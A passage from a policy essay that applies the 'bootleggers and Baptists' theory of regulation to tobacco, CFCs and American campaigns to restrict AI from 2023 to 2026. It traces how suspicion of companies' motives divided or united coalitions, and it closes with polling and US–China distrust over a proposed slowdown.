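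The two cases probably differ mainly in what each company had to sell. DuPont could make more money by replacing the harmful product, so its interests aligned with the public's for several years. Philip Morris still earned most of its money from cigarettes, so it could profit from a law that made smoking look better regulated, but a law that ended smoking would have destroyed its main business.

### What suspicion does to an alliance

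People who distrust an ally may keep supporting the same bill but refuse to appear with that ally in public. Philip Morris and several health charities backed a tobacco bill in 2004. After it failed, a Philip Morris executive said the company had "partnered" with the charities, and they wrote to demand that it stop using the word. The charities lost little by distancing themselves, since two groups can lobby for the same bill separately. Companies also avoid allies who might embarrass them. *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* describes a "fear of association" among businesses that opposed European smoking bans.

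Others want to exclude the suspect partner. Glantz and colleagues argued that the tobacco industry should have no seats on the FDA's committee, citing guidelines to a World Health Organization treaty under which governments should keep tobacco employees off any body that sets tobacco policy. Exclusion makes it harder for a company to shape a bill's details in its favor, but a company with nothing to gain from the bill may spend money to defeat it.

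A third response is to ask for proof of good faith, which is difficult to provide with a safeguard you designed yourself. From 2017 Philip Morris International, a separate company that sells Marlboro outside the United States, funded a foundation that was supposed to reduce the harms of tobacco. Health groups shunned it. In 2023 the company announced that the foundation would change its name and become more independent, according to *Philip Morris International's Massive Public Relations Campaign* by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The Campaign was not persuaded.

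Partners can sometimes rely on written terms without believing each other's stated reasons. In 1986, European chemical companies suspected that DuPont wanted limits on CFCs because it had secretly made a breakthrough with substitutes. DuPont was just as wary of them, and it supported the treaty to protect the ozone layer only once American officials could assure it that no clause would give the Europeans an advantage.

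An alliance can narrow its demands to those that every member can support for its own reasons. British campaigners against tobacco have been unusually successful, and *E-Cigarettes* reports that analysts partly credit their ability to work together without always sharing the same values. But the members who cared most about a dropped demand may leave. SourceWatch's *FDA tobacco bill watch* records that one Black organisation withdrew its support for the tobacco bill because the bill exempted menthol cigarettes, which made up about 70% of the cigarettes that African Americans smoked.

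Suspicion can also lead the partner that profits to hide its role while staying in the alliance. Philip Morris tried to hide its support for two bills in 2001. One of its executives told a newspaper that the company had "significant problems" with one of them, while the company's public relations firm seems to have been preparing talking points for that bill's sponsor. One of the company's lawyers told a congressman that it was "actually a good thing" that other tobacco companies were opposed, because the bill would then look less like a favour to the industry. Voters who saw only the health charities would have had no reason to ask who had helped write the details.

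### Why opponents spread suspicion

Suppose a bill needs 60 votes. Moral campaigners can deliver 45 and the companies that would profit can deliver 20, for a total of 65. An opponent may find it easier to convince the campaigners that the companies are using them than to persuade six of those legislators that the bill is bad. If the bill then loses a third of the campaigners' votes, it fails with 50, even though nobody has changed their mind about the problem it was meant to solve.

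An accusation about motives is also easier to make than a case against a proposed law, and harder to answer. The accused can't prove what their motives are, and every denial reminds people of the charge. The opponent doesn't need to offer an alternative either, because if the alliance breaks up, existing law stays in place.

An internal Philip Morris document, quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise*, recommended weakening the company's critics by reducing their funding, damaging their credibility and driving "a wedge between various anti groups". The company was also offering itself as a partner to some of those groups. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* argued that the company's support for FDA regulation was splitting the movement, as the company had intended. Campaigners who warned against Philip Morris were therefore right about its motives, but they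 may have helped it by quarrelling with the health charities.

### When to accept a partner with poor motives

An advocate who wants results may reasonably care more about what a partner will help pass than about the partner's motives. Suppose a strong law would save 100,000 lives, but campaigners have only a 10% chance of passing it. With a self-interested company's help, they have a 60% chance of passing a weaker law that would save 40,000. Pursuing the strong law would save 10,000 lives on average and pursuing the weaker one would save 24,000, so they should take the company's help even if its executives care only about money.

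The answer changes if the chance of the strong law rises above 24%. Glantz and colleagues thought something similar had happened with tobacco. The health charities negotiated the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to control Washington for years, and kept to them after Democrats won the 2008 election.

A weak law can also prevent a better one. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs and, in exchange, barred states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising, a ban that lasted 44 years. The companies could also cite the warnings in their defense when sick smokers sued them. Campaigners who counted only the benefit of the warnings would have badly overestimated what they had won.

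Maxwell and Briscoe draw a more hopeful lesson from DuPont. A rule rarely helps or hurts every company in an industry equally, so environmentalists can look for the likely winners and form what Maxwell and Briscoe call coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The advocates still have to watch the details after their partner has what it wants, as they did in 1990.

### Where the theory falls short

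Yandle called his theory crude, and the claim that a law needs both kinds of supporter is probably too strong. Congress made airline flights smoke-free in stages between 1988 and 2000, despite fierce opposition from the tobacco industry, and Glantz and colleagues credit a united public health movement. The theory is hard to refute, though, because almost every rule helps some business. A follower of Yandle might reply that airlines saved money on cleaning. If any business that gains counts as a bootlegger, few laws could be counterexamples.

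The famous cases are also mostly laws that passed. To learn whether mixed alliances win more often, researchers would also have to count the ones that failed. Samples (2010) reviewed a large study of American lobbying, which found that money and lobbyists had little relation to outcomes for single groups or coalitions. Those results cast doubt on how much the bootleggers' money helps, though they don't directly test the combination of moral and commercial support.

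The theory also gives no way to distinguish believers from beneficiaries, and someone can be both. When the government restricted logging on federal land to protect the northern spotted owl, timber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned its own forests, reported first-quarter profits 81% higher than a year earlier. The profits show that the company gained, but not whether anyone there cared about owls. Yandle noticed in 1999 that bootleggers had begun to turn up "in Baptist costumes", when corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming.

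Yandle's point about details suggests that legislators can test a company's motives by changing a bill so that it protects the public just as well but no longer benefits the company, then seeing whether the company still supports it. In 2000, when a draft tobacco bill would have removed Philip Morris's protection from certain lawsuits, its chief lobbyist told Senate staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill that did so.

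## How suspicion has shaped American campaigns to restrict AI

Since 2023, Americans have campaigned for a pause in AI development, for state and federal AI laws, and for a ban on superintelligence. Doubts about motives arose in every campaign, but they didn't always help opponents of restriction. They hurt the campaigns most when AI companies or their leaders were among those asking for rules. When companies sought favourable treatment instead, the same doubts united people who agreed on little else.

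### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause on the largest models, collected more than 30,000 signatures. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which compared language models to parrots because they string words together without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had worked on the paper. They might have seemed natural allies because they also thought companies were building ever larger models with too little care. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google after a dispute that began with the paper.

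Instead, the four published a hostile reply within days. They wrote that they had warned about what companies were already doing, such as taking people's data, exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands, and not about machines that rival human minds. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including labels for AI-generated material, but thought talk of powerful digital minds made the products look more capable than they were.

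Mitchell also questioned the motives behind the letter. She told Reuters that it promoted a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI". The institute's main funder at the time was Elon Musk's foundation. Few people yet knew that Musk had just incorporated an AI company, and when the news came out in April, the critics' suspicion of him looked better founded.

The quarrel probably didn't prevent a pause, because the companies would have had to agree to one and Congress was nowhere near imposing it. It did more harm afterwards, since two groups that both wanted binding rules for the same companies often made their cases to legislators separately. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that most of the 21 witnesses at a Senate subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 came from the technology industry. A united campaign might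 not have changed the witness list, which senators control. But at the last hearing, Mitchell testified alongside William Saunders, who had left OpenAI because he feared a catastrophe, and both asked for stronger outside oversight, which suggests that the two groups could have worked together.

### SB 1047 and the charge against Hendrycks

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test those models for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

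The bill had an unusual mix of supporters. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the student-founded group Encode, and an organisation that campaigns on economic security. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 people in film and television. In August, Musk said it was "a tough call" but supported the bill. Backing the pause letter had required no sacrifice from him, whereas this bill would have applied to xAI as well as OpenAI.

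OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's investment firm and several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Among other changes, it asked them to remove the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of its requests. Amodei then told the governor that the benefits of the bill "likely outweigh its costs", which fell short of a full endorsement.

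Opponents said the bill would crush start-ups and open-source developers. Wiener agreed to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model, but the main opponents did not change sides. That makes it less likely that small developers were their only concern, although some also thought any liability for what customers did with a model was unfair.

The accusation that hurt the supporters most was about one of them, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models. In July 2024 the online magazine *Pirate Wires* pointed out that a law requiring tests and audits might bring Gray Swan customers. Andrew Ng probably had Hendrycks in mind when he wrote that some people stood to gain by selling compliance services.

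The conflict of interest was real. Hendrycks's organisation was sponsoring a law that could have raised the value of his shares, whatever he believed about extinction. He responded by giving up his stake in Gray Swan. He told the news site TechCrunch that he wanted to "send a clear signal", and invited the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to prove their own motives by doing the same. None of them did so publicly. (The editor of *Pirate Wires*, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture-capital firm that had invested in OpenAI.)

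Giving up shares is better evidence of sincerity than denying that they matter, because it costs money. But outsiders didn't know what Hendrycks's stake was worth, and he may have expected keeping it to do more damage to his reputation. Critics could also still point to the millions of dollars his organisation had received from Open Philanthropy, which he couldn't give up without closing down much of its work.

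More than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers publicly supported the bill in September, some of them contradicting their employers. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He didn't mention anyone's motives. Opponents talked about the charge against Hendrycks for weeks, but opposition from the companies and from senior figures in Newsom's own party probably mattered more.

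### The defeat of a ban on state AI laws

In 2025 the companies' opponents had the easier task. On 22 May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. David Sacks and many technology companies supported the clause, arguing that firms couldn't comply with fifty different sets of rules.

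Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to the clause. Child-safety groups, unions and musicians joined them for their own reasons. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against it on his podcast. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she would have voted no had she known the clause was in it. Amodei also opposed the clause, in an essay for *The New York Times*, but the alliance did not depend on him.

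Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, accepted a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and protected some laws on children and artists. She withdrew her support a day later, saying the clause could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep the ban, also voted to remove it once he had lost.

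These opponents only had to share a doubt that AI companies would behave well without state laws. They did not have to agree about superintelligence, or even think that their allies were honest. Philip Morris's opponents had seen suspicion divide people who were trying to pass a law. Here suspicion united people, because the alliance only had to keep Congress from doing what the companies needed.

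The victory was incomplete. Supporters of the ban tried and failed to attach it to the defence bill that autumn. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new, much shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Prince Harry, Meghan and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. By the end of the year more than 100,000 people had signed.

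Musk, Altman and Amodei did not sign the statement, which made it harder to dismiss as a plot by the leading companies. A prohibition would have stopped the work those companies were spending the most money on, and no company could have hoped to gain a lead from it. Critics who had accused the institute in 2023 of serving Musk would have found it hard to repeat that charge.

But the statement was also easy to sign, because the institute left out who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would measure scientific agreement, and what to do about other countries. Bannon and Rice would probably have answered those questions very differently. An alliance can grow very broad if its members put off such questions, but Sanders and Bannon faced some of them a year later.

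### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the institute was collecting signatures, OpenAI was investigating whether some of its critics were working for Musk. It used his lawsuit against the company to subpoena documents from at least seven non-profit organisations, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies' promises.

On 10 October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said publicly that a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI asked for information about Encode's funding, and also for his private messages about SB 53, the transparency law that Encode was then helping to pass through the California legislature. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's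 side of the case, and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it.

Kwon had a point about funding, since a court might want to know if Musk was secretly paying for briefs that supported him, and he had been a large donor to the Future of Life Institute. Encode and the Midas Project denied that he funded them. But Encode's messages about SB 53 had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so it is hard to justify requesting them as evidence in the case.

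Joshua Achiam, whom Musk had once called a "jackass" for worrying about safety, was now OpenAI's head of mission alignment. He wrote publicly that he might be risking his whole career and that "this doesn't seem great".

A subpoena can harm an organisation even if the suspicion behind it is mistaken. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. OpenAI could easily afford the lawyers, while a charity with a handful of staff had to spend time and money proving its independence. Most of the groups had little to do with one another before the subpoenas, which gave them a common grievance against OpenAI.

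### Rival campaign funds

By then both sides were preparing for the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million, much of it from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Super PACs are campaign funds that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light national rules in place of state laws. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs of its own.

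Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, responded by founding Public First to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's campaigning arm. The donation helped supporters of regulation compete, but it also let their opponents truthfully say that an AI company was paying for the campaign.

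Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplied the immigration authorities, rather than trying to persuade Democratic voters that AI needed fewer rules. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, had co-founded Palantir. The group evidently expected to win more votes by attacking Bores's past than by arguing for its own position on AI.

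Anthropic's money caused trouble among Democrats too. In a March 2026 Democratic primary in North Carolina, a fund linked to Public First spent more than $1 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee. Her challenger, Nida Allam, had the support of Bernie Sanders and made the AI money a campaign issue. Foushee won narrowly. Anthropic and Sanders were on opposite sides of the race even though both wanted stricter rules for AI.

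Sanders later challenged AI chief executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates "who are fighting for serious guardrails on AI", as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Anthropic could reply that its money mostly helped such candidates. Someone who thinks no company should pay to choose its own regulators would object to spending for or against these candidates.

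### Trump's "hoax" and Vance's "Trojan horse"

Amodei's September 2026 essay tested whether company leaders could ask for restrictions and be believed. Trump called warnings of AI catastrophe a hoax on 14 September, and in posts on his social network he described them as a "SICK conspiracy" by traitors and leakers. He also wrote that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*. Trump added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

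Vice-President JD Vance was more careful. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared the request to a Trojan horse. But he said that AI obviously carried risks and that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* noted that he didn't explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

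Trump and Vance both distrusted the companies, but Trump dismissed the danger along with the people warning of it. Vance took the motives of those people as a reason to read any proposed law closely, which is sensible whoever proposes it. His suspicion was compatible with strict regulation and even with a slowdown, though he didn't endorse a slowdown.

The companies had made this suspicion easier to hold. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that when Vance spoke, none of them had named a model that the plan would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models earlier in the month. TechRadar thought it would be unreasonable to judge the proposal by whether a company delayed a model within four days, but said the next step had to be measurable.

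### The antitrust waiver

Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver suffered more than any other part of his plan. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to put an exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill. The idea became much harder to defend after the essay.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulations would protect incumbents from new competitors and the exemption would let them avoid competing with each other. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

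Smaller companies complained too. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver. Cohere sells competing models, so Gomez also had a commercial reason to object. OpenAI then weakened Amodei's case when its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not see why the companies needed a waiver to talk about it.

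On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, answered the executives' requests with "no, no, no". He refused to give the companies the exemption or let them write the regulations, and he accused them of already colluding. He said that he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that he was tired of hearing about "the end of the world, but don't blame us".

Hawley still wanted to regulate the companies. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he planned a bill that would make companies pay for harm done by agents they had designed recklessly. The bill would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards, and it would make users liable if they deployed agents recklessly. He predicted that companies would then give "a little bit more attention"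 to how they trained their models.

Someone can support Hawley's bill without believing anything Amodei says, because legislators don't have to decide how large the danger is before passing a liability law. The bill would do less to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Liability also might not deter a company that expected a disaster to bankrupt it, since it could never pay the damages.

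A week later the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Ferguson and Hawley had good reasons to refuse a broad exemption. But the refusal meant that companies still faced legal risk if they openly agreed to slow down, and in September the president didn't want a law requiring them to slow down either.

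### Sanders and Bannon

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at a "Pro-Human Assembly" that the Future of Life Institute had organised in Washington. The other speakers included Blackburn, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the conservative congressman Chip Roy, the head of a teachers' union and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

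Distrust of the companies did much to hold this alliance together. Sanders objected to letting "a handful of oligarchs" make the decisions, and named Musk, the institute's former patron, among them. Bannon said nobody could trust an oligarch because "they're disingenuous and they lie", The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reported. He also accused the companies of using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel", according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*.

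Sacks had made almost the same accusation, but Bannon used it to argue for restricting AI. He thought the companies had covered up the danger for years and were admitting it only because they had to, while Sacks and Trump thought the companies were exaggerating it. All three men were suspicious of Amodei, but that suspicion could support opposite policies, depending on whether they believed AI was dangerous.

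A spokesperson for Sanders said that the two speakers were not coordinating and didn't want to share a stage, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026). The health charities had treated Philip Morris in much the same way. Sanders had nothing to fear from Bannon's finances, but he may have worried about what his own voters would think.

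They disagreed about remedies too. Sanders promised a bill to impose his pause and his ban on superintelligence. Bannon didn't want to wait for Congress and said, "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action." That action would have had to come from Trump, who had called the whole danger a hoax the day before. Sanders also wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut the country off from American technology.

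Curi concluded that the event also showed the limits of the new alliance, because the speakers wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on which ones. An alliance that agrees mainly on whom to distrust can stop a waiver or a ban on state laws, but it will have more trouble passing a law, because its members have to agree on the text.

### The White House accord

The companies and the White House produced a text first. On 29 September, after a lunch, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology leaders: Amodei, Musk, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign.

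Zuckerberg did much to shape the pledge, as Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. The previous week he had sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner, where they discussed worries about AI regulation. He then talked to Huang about principles that the big companies could all accept, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped persuade them, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Both men had been among the executives most sceptical of an industry-wide slowdown, and the pledge they organised was the industry's official response to the call for one.

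Their influence is easy to see in the result. Each company promised to do four things:

1. monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and make sure that they don't break into other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

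The signatories declared that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely, which had been Zuckerberg's position all along, and none of them promised to slow down. They agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that they also said it might make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Two weeks earlier he had accused Amodei of faking his virtue, but now he was relying on Amodei's word. If the companies were as devious as Trump had said, a promise that no court could enforce was a poor way to control them. The accord makes more sense if Trump objected mainly to new rules rather than to the people asking for them.

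WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Amodei signed but told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. His signature is weak evidence of his motives, because refusing would have offended a president who had already punished Anthropic once that year, and he still asked Congress for much stricter laws two months after signing.

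Critics also worried about relying on the companies' good intentions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said it was crucial that those intentions matched the public's interests. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on internet and society at Harvard, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

### Does distrust of AI companies reduce support for rules?

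Politicians who accuse AI companies of bad faith often seem to assume that voters who distrust the companies will also distrust the rules the companies ask for. Several polls from 2026 make it possible to check part of that assumption.

Quinnipiac University asked about trust most directly, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC asked about the pace of development, as Labow (2026) described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether companies were doing enough to prevent harm, as The Straits Times reported. Only Verasight asked why companies propose regulations, in the June survey included in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

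| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Margin of error | Distrust | Support for restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 | ±2.8 points | 43% think the industry's proposed rules mainly benefit the companies | 89% want outside review of the most powerful systems before release |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | ±3 points | 73% worry that companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 55% call a slowdown good, 13% bad |
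| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | ±3.5 points | 74% have little or no trust in AI company leaders | 86% want independent safety standards, even if they slow development |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | ±2.9 points | 39% trust neither party to handle AI well | 64% think AI is developing too fast |

Americans distrust AI companies and want to restrict them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of respondents had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Asked what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported.

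These totals don't show exactly how many people hold both opinions, but they do set a minimum. Out of every 100 people in the Quinnipiac poll, 74 distrusted the companies' leaders and 14 did not support independent standards. Even if all 14 were among the distrustful, the other 60 would still support the standards, so at least 81% of those who distrusted the leaders supported them. In the Verasight poll, 43 of every 100 people thought the industry's proposals mainly served the companies, and by the same reasoning at least 32 of those 43 still wanted outside review.

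Distrust therefore doesn't stop most people from supporting rules, but the published totals don't show whether it raises or lowers their support. If the 14 people who did not support standards were all distrustful, distrust would go with lower support. If they were all among the 26 who did not express distrust, it would go with higher support.

Even a full breakdown wouldn't show whether either opinion caused the other. Someone frightened by the attack on Hugging Face, for example, might come to distrust OpenAI and want regulation at the same time. Pollsters could learn more by describing the same rule to two random groups and telling only one of them that Anthropic supports it, but none of these polls did that.

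CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS linked people's doubts that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own to a wider demand for government restrictions. But very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country needed it to compete.

Distrust also seems to affect whom people want in charge. In the Verasight poll, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, while 16% preferred the company. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June poll by an advocacy group in which voters chose government-led standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The group campaigns for regulation and chose the questions, so its figures deserve more caution, but they are consistent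 with the Verasight result.

People may want these rules for reasons other than the executives' warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when made to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A voter who fears fraud, job losses or surveillance can want a safety law without sharing Amodei's fear of losing control of AI.

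Trump's accusations had not persuaded most Republicans that AI was developing at an acceptable pace. AP-NORC began its interviews ten days after he called the warnings a hoax, and 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But only 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more than the Republican Party on AI, and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

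People who don't trust companies to police themselves want the government to do it, but many of them don't trust politicians on AI either, which is a problem for anyone who wants strict rules. Most people support a law in principle, but they may become suspicious of a particular bill once they hear who helped write it. The polls measured support for general ideas, not for bills that opponents had spent months attacking.

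### The midterm elections

Candidates from both parties ran against the expansion of AI in the autumn campaign, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). They had local reasons as well as fears about superintelligence. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of adults said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March.

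Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the industry's campaign funds had done badly while funds supporting safety rules had done well. This is only weak evidence that voters punished companies for trying to buy influence, because the year favoured Democrats anyway and Anthropic's money had helped the winning side.

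Trump had softened by then, saying in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But suspicion of Amodei continued after the election. When he published the second part of his essay on 30 November, a social-media user suggested retitling the first part "We Must Regulate My Competition". HotAir reprinted the joke the next day and called for more cynicism.

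The new Congress takes over in January 2027. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would have to sign it unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

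## How suspicion between the United States and China affects a slowdown

In September 2026 President Trump and the Chinese government both rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and each thought it would help the other country. They were reacting to different parts of his essay. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down, which Trump said could let China pull ahead. He also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and Beijing took this to be the real purpose of the call.

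### The American fear of losing the lead

According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, Trump said that weekend, "Whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted.

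If American AI developers stood still for a year, Chinese developers probably couldn't keep up their present pace, which would otherwise put China in the lead. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones (a practice called distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans so closely.

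Suppose Chinese companies gain six months of progress by learning from American models, and American companies start holding each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, and the gap would stay about the same. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. These estimates are rough, and Chinese developers might find other ways to keep up, but the few months Sacks cites still seem to be a reason to limit a slowdown rather than rule one out.

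Amodei accepts such a limit. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people can object to any slowdown by saying the United States must get ahead first, however large its lead already is.

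### Why Chinese officials suspect containment

According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", The Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

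*Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives the fullest version of the charge. It claims that Amodei plans to choke off China first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. It lists three measures as hostile: the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and better security against the theft of model weights. The third is a poor example, since companies would have to guard their weights against criminals even if China had no AI industry.

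Chinese officials had this suspicion long before anyone in Washington was discussing a slowdown. In May 2025 the commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China", in a statement translated in Bishop (2025), *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*.

Scholars also suggested a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people think AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. American critics of Anthropic have made similar arguments.

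Two days later, Global Times interviewed more experts for Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. They said that Amodei, who wanted to slow down, and Johnson, who didn't, were both trying to contain China. If slowing down and speeding up both prove hostility, no American policy could count against their theory. The experts were talking to a state newspaper, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think in private.

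One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, made a testable prediction. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Google's decision to carry on supports his prediction, though Anthropic's six-week delay in November is slight evidence against it.

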